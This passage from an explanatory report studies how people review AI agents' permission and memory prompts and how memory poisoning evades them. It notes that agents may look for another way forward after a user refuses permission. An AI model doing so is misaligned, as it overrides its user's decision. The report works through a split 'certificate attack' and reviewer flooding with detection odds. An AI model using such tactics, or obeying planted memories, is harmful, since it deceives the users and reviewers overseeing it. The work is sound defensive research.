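That argument is weak, because a person who trusts an agent more has good reason to inspect its work less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so better code would produce the same negative correlation, with more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers read every line.

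The study has better evidence against some other explanations. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter, so easier reviews are unlikely to be the reason. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This contrast rules out a general drop in standards, but trust in agents would explain it at least as well as habituation would.

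The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time. If approvals rose only because the agents improved during 2025, they should have risen with the date for everyone, regardless of experience. In separate models for 343 of the reviewers, approval rose with experience for 65% of them but with the date for only 46%. Improvement in the agents is therefore less likely to explain the whole rise. Trust could still explain some of it, since trust also grows with experience, and people may have learned over time which jobs to give an agent.

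The typical time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was presumably spent in the queue, so the increase suggests that reviewers were busier but doesn't show how long they spent reading. Requests that had waited longer were hardly more likely to be approved.

The study did not measure whether the code was good, as its authors acknowledge. It therefore can't show whether reviewers grew less careful and let through more faulty changes in their last reviews than in their first, or learned to approve more good changes while catching as many bad ones. The rise in approvals is well established, but the habituation in the paper's title is only one possible reason for it.

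### What programmers say about permission prompts

Agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or editing a file. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Their answers included all three causes, sometimes from the same person.

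A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. That could be habituation or trust. A similar share (31.8%) said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, which is clearly trust. Workload was the most common complaint, though it concerned a slightly different task. Of the respondents, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's written reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something.

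Respondents also said they were more careful with some requests than others, with 76.6% giving extra scrutiny to requests to write or delete files or to gain more powerful access, and 63.6% to unexpected requests. A purely habituated user would not make such distinctions. However, this selective caution would do little against compositional poisoning. A request to remember the name of the company's auditor looks harmless, so a person who reserved her attention for dangerous requests would not examine it closely.

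These accounts are self-reported and not entirely consistent. Although 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. The researchers suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. They connect this with approval fatigue, but attentive users could approve just as many if their agent mostly made sensible requests.

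### When people turn the prompts off

Many users respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing file access from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses not shown to cause harm. The researchers judged that the user's part in reviewing the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290.

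In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to overlook. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. (Six reports must belong to both groups.) One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed any code hidden in the script to run, and reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped.

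The study is therefore not a count of people who clicked past a clear warning. Zhong and colleagues plausibly attribute the use of automatic approval to the hundreds of prompts a single session can produce, but the reports can't show how many users switched it on for that reason. Some may have wanted the agent to work overnight. Public reports also leave out most cases where a prompt worked, since few people post about a deletion they refused.

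A designer who adds memory prompts to make an assistant safer may end up with users who read none of them, if enough users find the setting that turns prompts off. Users would also find it harder to learn from an unread memory prompt than from an unread file prompt. In 83% of the file reports that recorded when users discovered the harm, they noticed at once. A missing folder is easy to see, but the finance manager sees only a supplier recommendation with sensible reasons.

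### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

People who approve without reading might still notice later that the assistant is behaving oddly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people, most of them frequent AI users. Each participant used an agent for three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task, for instance with a hidden note in a CV or a poisoned source that made it recommend malicious software. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

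Participants saw one of three kinds of warning, and the share who noticed something depended on which.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
| --- | --- |
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% of people shown the disclaimer correctly described the attack, compared with 17.2% of those who got the interrupting alert.

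The ranking again suggests that design matters, although the gap between the reminder and the alert could be chance. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the exact differences deserve some caution. The study had no tasks with an uncompromised agent. The count included people who answered "unsure", so some may have been reporting an ordinary mistake.

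The alert appeared only when something was wrong, which gave users a clue that a prompt for every memory write would not. Even so, it helped most when people could check the problem easily. In a web-search task, noticing rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. In an email task, where the agent leaked information and deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

The results slightly favour trust over workload as the cause. People who reported low trust in the agent's answers during a task noticed something in 23.19% of cases, compared with 7.02% for those with higher trust. However, people who spot a problem will naturally trust the agent less, so the low trust may have resulted from noticing. Stress made almost no difference, but it is only a rough stand-in for workload. The evidence on trust before the experiment, which noticing could not have affected, is mixed.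 People who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust than the rest (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), but in another of the paper's analyses, people with low and high initial trust noticed at almost the same rate (8.21% and 8.33%).

The participants spent about 40 minutes on the whole study, so Li and colleagues can't show whether the interrupting alert would still work after weeks of use. They call for studies that follow people over weeks or months.

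### Do people notice memory updates?

Much less research covers memory itself, and it comes mainly from interviews. For *Ghost of the past* (2024), Zhang, Ye and colleagues interviewed 40 people in China, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Thirty were unaware of the notification that appears when the system adds to its memory, and 35 had never opened the page for managing memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything, so nobody was going through the entries one by one.

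The study doesn't show that the 30 had grown tired of notifications. ChatGPT's memory was new, only five of the 40 participants understood that an assistant could keep information long term, and the paper doesn't establish that all 30 had been shown a notification. The participants were also young, with an average age under 23.

In a second set of interviews, Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked 18 people in China whether they had noticed memory updates (*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, 2025). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for retrieval from a searchable store.) The paper doesn't report how many had. One participant had clearly seen the notices, and complained that ChatGPT showed what it had added to memory but never which memories it was using. The same person had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing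 it. Another wasn't sure that ChatGPT had a memory.

Several participants believed that an assistant remembers things only within the current conversation. People may therefore miss a signal for reasons other than habituation, workload or trust. Someone who sees "Memory updated" and thinks the effect will end when she closes the window has no reason to check what changed, however attentive she is. A better explanation of the feature might help her more than fewer notifications.

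People also have little reason to watch for memory updates, since ChatGPT itself started about 95% of the saves that Zaman and Hoque and Dash, Wu and colleagues examined. Even so, some people interviewed in 2025 wanted more involvement. One imagined an icon that would show each update and ask whether to accept it. Interviews can't show whether that person would still read the icon's message after 200 updates.

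No published experiment appears to have varied the number of memory notifications and measured how many planted entries people detect. To separate the possible causes of missed entries, an experiment would have to separately vary how many notifications people saw in previous weeks and how many they receive on the day of the planted entry, which usually go together. If only the earlier notifications made people miss more entries, the cause would be habituation or trust, and if only the same-day notifications did, it would be workload.

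### One prompt in ten

Without such an experiment, a calculation can still illustrate how inattention would affect the certificate attack. Suppose the finance manager gets 203 memory prompts, 200 for genuine entries and three for the planted ones. This would take about four months at the higher of the earlier estimates, about 51 prompts a month. Suppose also that she reads each prompt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and approves the rest unread.

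The chance that she misses all three planted entries is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so she reads at least one of them 27.1% of the time. The chance that she reads all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The table shows the same calculation for more attentive users.

| Share of prompts read | Reads at least one planted entry | Reads at least two | Reads all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 57.8% | 15.6% | 1.6% |
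| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

If an attack consists of a single overt entry, the user's chance of seeing it equals the share of prompts they read. For a split attack, the difference between the columns matters. Even a careless user is fairly likely to read one fragment, but that helps only if the fragment looks wrong by itself. If the user has to recognise the attack from the combination of fragments, the last column is the relevant one.

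The 200 genuine prompts don't appear in the formula, but they affect the share of prompts she reads. If she has the patience for only 20 prompts and picks them at random, she reads all three planted entries about 64% of the time when there are 20 genuine prompts, and about 0.1% of the time when there are 200.

Assuming that she reads entries at random makes her reading seem more uniform than it would be. If one user in ten read everything and the other nine read nothing, the average would still be 10%, but the chance of reading all three planted entries would be 10% instead of 0.1%, and the chance of reading at least one would be 10% instead of 27%. A habituated user's attention would also fade over time. Suppose she has a 50% chance of reading the first planted entry, 20% for the second and 5% for the third. The average is 25%, but she has only a 0.5% chance of reading all three, compared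 with 1.6% if her attention stayed at 25%. Her chance of reading at least one is slightly higher, at 62% instead of 58%.

### Remembering what the earlier prompts said

Even a user who reads every prompt sees the planted entries one at a time. When the entry about the Keystone certificate arrives, the screen doesn't show that she approved a note about her auditor's requirements six weeks ago and another naming the auditor three weeks after that. She has to remember both among all the genuine entries she approved in between. If she had a 30% chance of remembering each, she would recall both only 9% of the time. A diligent reader is therefore limited more by memory than by attention. Someone who reads one prompt in ten has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of reading all three prompts and remembering the first two entries when the third arrives.

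The 30% figure is invented, but people do seem to retain little from prompts they dismiss. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2006 laboratory study in which 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a browser warning without reading it. Only one could later tell the researchers what it had said. Those participants had been asked to look out for fake websites, and the researchers presumably questioned them minutes later, not weeks.

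The finance manager is more likely to stop the attack by refusing a single entry for some other reason, but inattention makes such a refusal less likely too.

Reading fewer prompts also changes the attacker's best choice. In the earlier illustration, where the user read every prompt, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time with a single overt entry and 35% when split across three entries. If she reads only one prompt in ten, the overt entry succeeds about 47% of the time and the split attack 40%, because the attacker no longer gains much from hiding the instruction but still has to get all three entries stored. With these numbers, splitting works better only if she reads more than about 40% of her prompts. Below that, the attacker has little reason to hide the instruction unless an automatic check reads the prompts she skips.

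## How can approval be designed so that people still read it?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products ask users to approve actions while a task is running. This protects users who read the prompts, but a single coding task can produce dozens of them. Developers of AI agents have tried several ways to reduce approval prompts, with mixed results.

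The usual remedies have drawbacks. An "always allow" button widens what the agent may do, and only two of the products let users narrow those permissions later. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% according to Anthropic, but a badly configured sandbox protects little. A research system called RTBAS requests approval only for risky actions. It stopped every targeted attack in tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, yet none of the 21 products uses it. Wang and colleagues conclude that no existing design provides strong protection with little user effort, although they judged protection and effort without measuring them.

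Memory prompts involve the same trade-off, but they are also difficult because an entry may do nothing for weeks after the user approves it. To compare the options, suppose the finance manager's assistant proposes the seven entries below. Attackers planted the last four. An entry has a "sensitive effect" if it would change permissions, payments, contacts or recommendations.

| Proposed entry | Source | Outside source? | Sensitive effect? |
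| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She prefers short answers | Her own message | No | No |
| The assistant may pay small invoices without asking | Her own message | No | Yes |
| The Lisbon office closes at noon on Fridays | A colleague's email | Yes | No |
| Month-end reports should also go to an outside address | An email | Yes | Yes |
| She wants payroll suppliers to meet her auditor's requirements | A newsletter | Yes | Yes |
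| Her company's auditor is Brook & Co. | A brochure | Yes | Probably not |
| Brook & Co. requires payroll suppliers to hold the Keystone certificate | A shared document | Yes | Perhaps |

### Which entries need a question?

Asking the user to approve every memory write would produce seven prompts. Asking only about entries with an outside source or a sensitive effect would produce six. The reduction should be larger in ordinary use, where most entries probably come from the user's own messages.

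Suppose only 50 of her 200 genuine entries meet either test. With the three certificate entries, she gets 53 prompts instead of 203. If she reads 20 prompts at random in either case, her chance of reading at least one certificate entry rises from 27% to 77%, but her chance of reading all three rises only from 0.1% to 5%.

Program code can apply the outside-source test if it records where each memory entry came from, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. But the attacker can influence how many approval prompts the test produces. A document with 50 true and useful facts could lead to 50 prompts before the one for the planted entry.

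Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this kind of flooding for a coding agent. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. After that, its chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system asked the reviewer to approve 88% of harmless actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When it asked for approval of 26%, the malicious action never got through behind 50 harmless ones, but it did once the attacker added enough harmless actions.

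With the same reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system asked about every action, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of all actions. These results follow from the fatigue rate Turan assumed, so they don't show how quickly real people tire. A memory system could limit flooding by putting all entries from one document into a single prompt.

### What a classifier would miss

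Recognising a sensitive effect takes judgement, so a product would probably leave it to a classifier, which can miss harmful entries or flag harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier that replaces most permission prompts in its coding agent. A quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A second, more careful stage reviewed what the first had flagged. Together, the two stages flagged 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the unauthorised ones. Both miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

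A classifier for memory entries with the same error rates would flag a fragment that looked exactly like a genuine entry only as often as it flags genuine entries.

| Result | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts caused by 200 genuine entries | 17 | About 1 |
| Chance of flagging an overt planted entry | 93% | 83% |
| Chance of flagging at least one of three genuine-looking fragments | 23% | 1% |

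For overt entries, this would work far better than having a user read one prompt in ten. For the fragments, even the first stage would do slightly worse than that user, who would find at least one 27% of the time by reading prompts at random. To flag at least one fragment half the time, the classifier would have to flag about 21% of genuine entries, or 41 of the 200. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* describes a similar problem with trust scores for memory, where a badly chosen threshold either blocks every entry or lets subtle attacks through.

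Asking the user about uncertain cases helps only if the classifier assigns those cases low confidence. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a classifier that sorted software tools by what they can do. In simulations of a rule against one kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The note naming the auditor is ordinary, so a classifier could reasonably label it that way with high confidence and not ask the user.

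### Rules written in advance

Users could also decide some cases in advance, for example by telling the assistant never to save payment instructions from emails. Yan tested rules for an agent's actions with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

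One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Total time |
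| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model handles some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group asked to approve everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its difference from the second group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules decided little in advance. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. It isn't possible to tell from the study why this group was so much more willing to approve.

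Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. The second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, although that difference could be chance. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason people approved these actions, because the session lasted about 11 minutes. Some participants may have liked what the assistant offered to do. In the third group, everyone the assistant asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes.

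A rule helps most when the user can choose "never" without losing much. In the study, "never" would have blocked all access to private information without blocking any required action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. For memory, a rule against saving new delivery addresses from outside text would stop the month-end report entry with little loss to the user. Stopping the certificate entries would take a much broader rule, such as saving nothing from newsletters, brochures or shared documents, which would also lose facts she wanted.

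### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem similar to compositional poisoning. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier step.

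The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four prompt designs. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The last two designs contained the same facts. One listed them in time order, while the other linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, without saying whether that effect broke the user's restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
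| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two designs. The sample is small, but this type of case is the most like the certificate attack.

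Better prompts also take longer to read. If every automatic write needed confirmation, ChatGPT users would see about 51 prompts a month, by the higher of the two earlier estimates. At 33 seconds each, these would take 28 minutes a month, compared with 14 minutes for the short version. Half the requests in the study were malicious, but in ordinary use nearly every entry would be harmless, so few people would probably keep reading that carefully.

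Some of this design would work well for memory. For the invoice permission, the prompt could quote the finance manager's remark beside the proposed entry, so she could see whether the assistant had broadened it. The assistant could also store the permission as separate fields for the action, the spending limit and the expiry date. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tests structured records of this kind. Program code keeps a permission only if its cited sources are valid and come from someone entitled to grant it.

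The consequences of the certificate entries are harder to find, because the entries don't break any restriction she has stated. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor to find the consequences that a prompt should show. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 30 of the 80 when it couldn't compare the action with the user's restriction. The monitor could also check a specific action, such as sending a particular file, but a proposed memory entry hasn't led to any action yet.

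### Reviewing related entries together

When the Keystone entry arrives, the assistant could search for stored entries that mention the same firm or subject and show all three together. It might also show that they came from a newsletter, a brochure and a shared document, and that together they would make it reject any payroll supplier without a Keystone certificate. The finance manager would not have to remember what she approved weeks earlier. If she read one prompt in ten, she would have a 10% chance of seeing all three entries, compared with 0.1% if they appeared in separate prompts.

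The entries need to be grouped by subject because they arrived about three weeks apart. A weekly summary would show each one alone, and a monthly summary would never show more than two. The group could also include harmless entries about the auditor, and an "approve all" button would let the user accept everything with one click.

No published experiment appears to have tested grouped review of memory entries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some indirect evidence, reporting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may examine a plan more carefully, but it also contains more to disagree with, and they may reject it just to get a better version.

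The timing of reviews matters too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes during multi-step tasks. A model timed the requests for confirmation by comparing how long a check would take with how long it would take to redo faulty work. Participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. Early checks should help with memory for the same reason, since later notes may build on a false entry. But the participants were correcting an agent's mistakes, not looking for claims designed to appear true.

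Grouped prompts also need an accurate description of the combined effect. A model would probably have to write that description, and Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary. The sources could mislead her as well, unless the assistant can discover that Firm A was behind all three documents.

### Asking before an action instead

The assistant could save outside claims without asking, then check with the user only when a claim is about to affect something important. *The Price of Safety* (2026) uses the term "act-time defences" for defences that work at this point. In the certificate case, the assistant would show the finance manager the three entries and their sources before recommending Firm A. She would then be choosing a supplier, so she would have a reason to call her auditor. An entry such as the Lisbon office's hours might never require a prompt.

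The prompt should also go to someone who can answer it. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes questions about the user's wishes, which the user can answer, from changing facts about the world, which need an outside check. The finance manager can say whether she wants suppliers to meet her auditor's requirements, but only Brook & Co. can say what those requirements are, so asking her to confirm the Keystone entry encourages her to guess.

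Models don't reliably make this distinction. Li and colleagues tested whether models would save a piece of information, use it once, check it or ask the user in 70 scenarios. With basic instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to check in 89% of the cases that called for it, but asked the user in only half of the 12 cases that required a question. With so few of those cases, the gap could be chance. When given tools instead of labels to choose from, the small model Gemma4-E4B never asked the user and saved the information in 41 of the 70 scenarios.

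Letting the model decide how much authority an entry has is also risky. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tested seven models on pairs of cases that differed only in whether the source of a stored claim had the authority to permit an action. When the notes didn't mention the source, the models took the action about half the time, whether or not the source had that authority. When the notes stated the source in words, the models still took 40.5% of the prohibited actions.

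*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. A stored claim gains authority only if at least two independent trusted sources support it, or if the user gives fresh approval for the specific action. Under this rule, repeating the Keystone claim in more brochures wouldn't help Firm A.

When and how often users see prompts depends on which actions the rule covers. If it covers payments and outgoing emails but not recommendations, the finance manager might see the first prompt when she pays Firm A, after signing the contract. If it covers every recommendation, she could get several prompts a day. The system must also identify which entries influenced the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the request, the retrieved entries, their sources and the actions or answers they affected. Without a record of what the entries affected,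 a prompt might list ten retrieved entries and leave her to work out which three mattered.

It is better to ask the user to confirm a permission when it is stored than each time it is used. At that point she has just said what she wants and can correct the wording. Asking her again before each small invoice, for example, would defeat the purpose of the permission.

### When the user doesn't answer

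*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval prompt state what will happen if the user doesn't respond, and that the agent pause in that case. For reversible actions, Yan suggests that the agent proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels, and that the user be able to undo the action later. But removing a memory entry doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done with it, so the safest default depends on what the assistant could do with the entry before it is removed.

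| Entry | What could happen without an answer |
| --- | --- |
| Short answers | The assistant saves it after a countdown, with an undo button |
| Permission to pay small invoices | The permission doesn't take effect |
| Lisbon office hours | The assistant may mention them, with the source |
| Outside address for reports | The proposal expires and nothing is sent |
| The three certificate entries | They stay unconfirmed and can't affect a recommendation |

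These defaults work only if the system can hold unconfirmed claims separately from trusted memory. Even then, unconfirmed claims can pile up, and a user who finds 40 of them waiting may approve them all at once. Letting old claims expire would prevent this, but it would also discard some useful entries.

A refusal also has to last. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another way forward when a user denies permission. If an agent did the same with memory, it might reword a refused entry and propose it again, so the next prompt should show that the user has already refused something similar.

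### Fewer prompts or automatic review?

The best evidence for fewer prompts comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default on several plans. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

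The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Only auto mode blocked the command in 800 cases, and only the tester did in six. Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

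Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers weren't risking their own code or data. The test also doesn't show how well people would review the few cases a classifier passed on to them. But skipping prompts is common outside the experiment, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

Wang and colleagues argue against leaving decisions to a model. However capable the model is, it has no access to preferences the user never stated, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the reviewing model as well as the agent. They also point out that none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, though Anthropic's new default has weakened that argument.

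*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers whose decisions they could barely see or influence. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its auto mode for high-stakes systems. In most of the misses its researchers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A planted memory claiming that the user had already given approval could make the same mistake more likely.

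Auto mode's classifier reduces that risk by reading only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not web pages or other tool results. A reviewer for memory could work the same way, comparing each proposed entry with what the user had said. But the finance manager's messages support neither the Keystone claim nor the Lisbon office's hours, so the reviewer would flag both and do little more than the outside-source test does.

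The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, unlike the certificate entries, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how well automatic review would handle the certificate attack. An automatic reviewer could still block obviously dangerous entries, such as the outside address for month-end reports, and leave her with fewer prompts to read.
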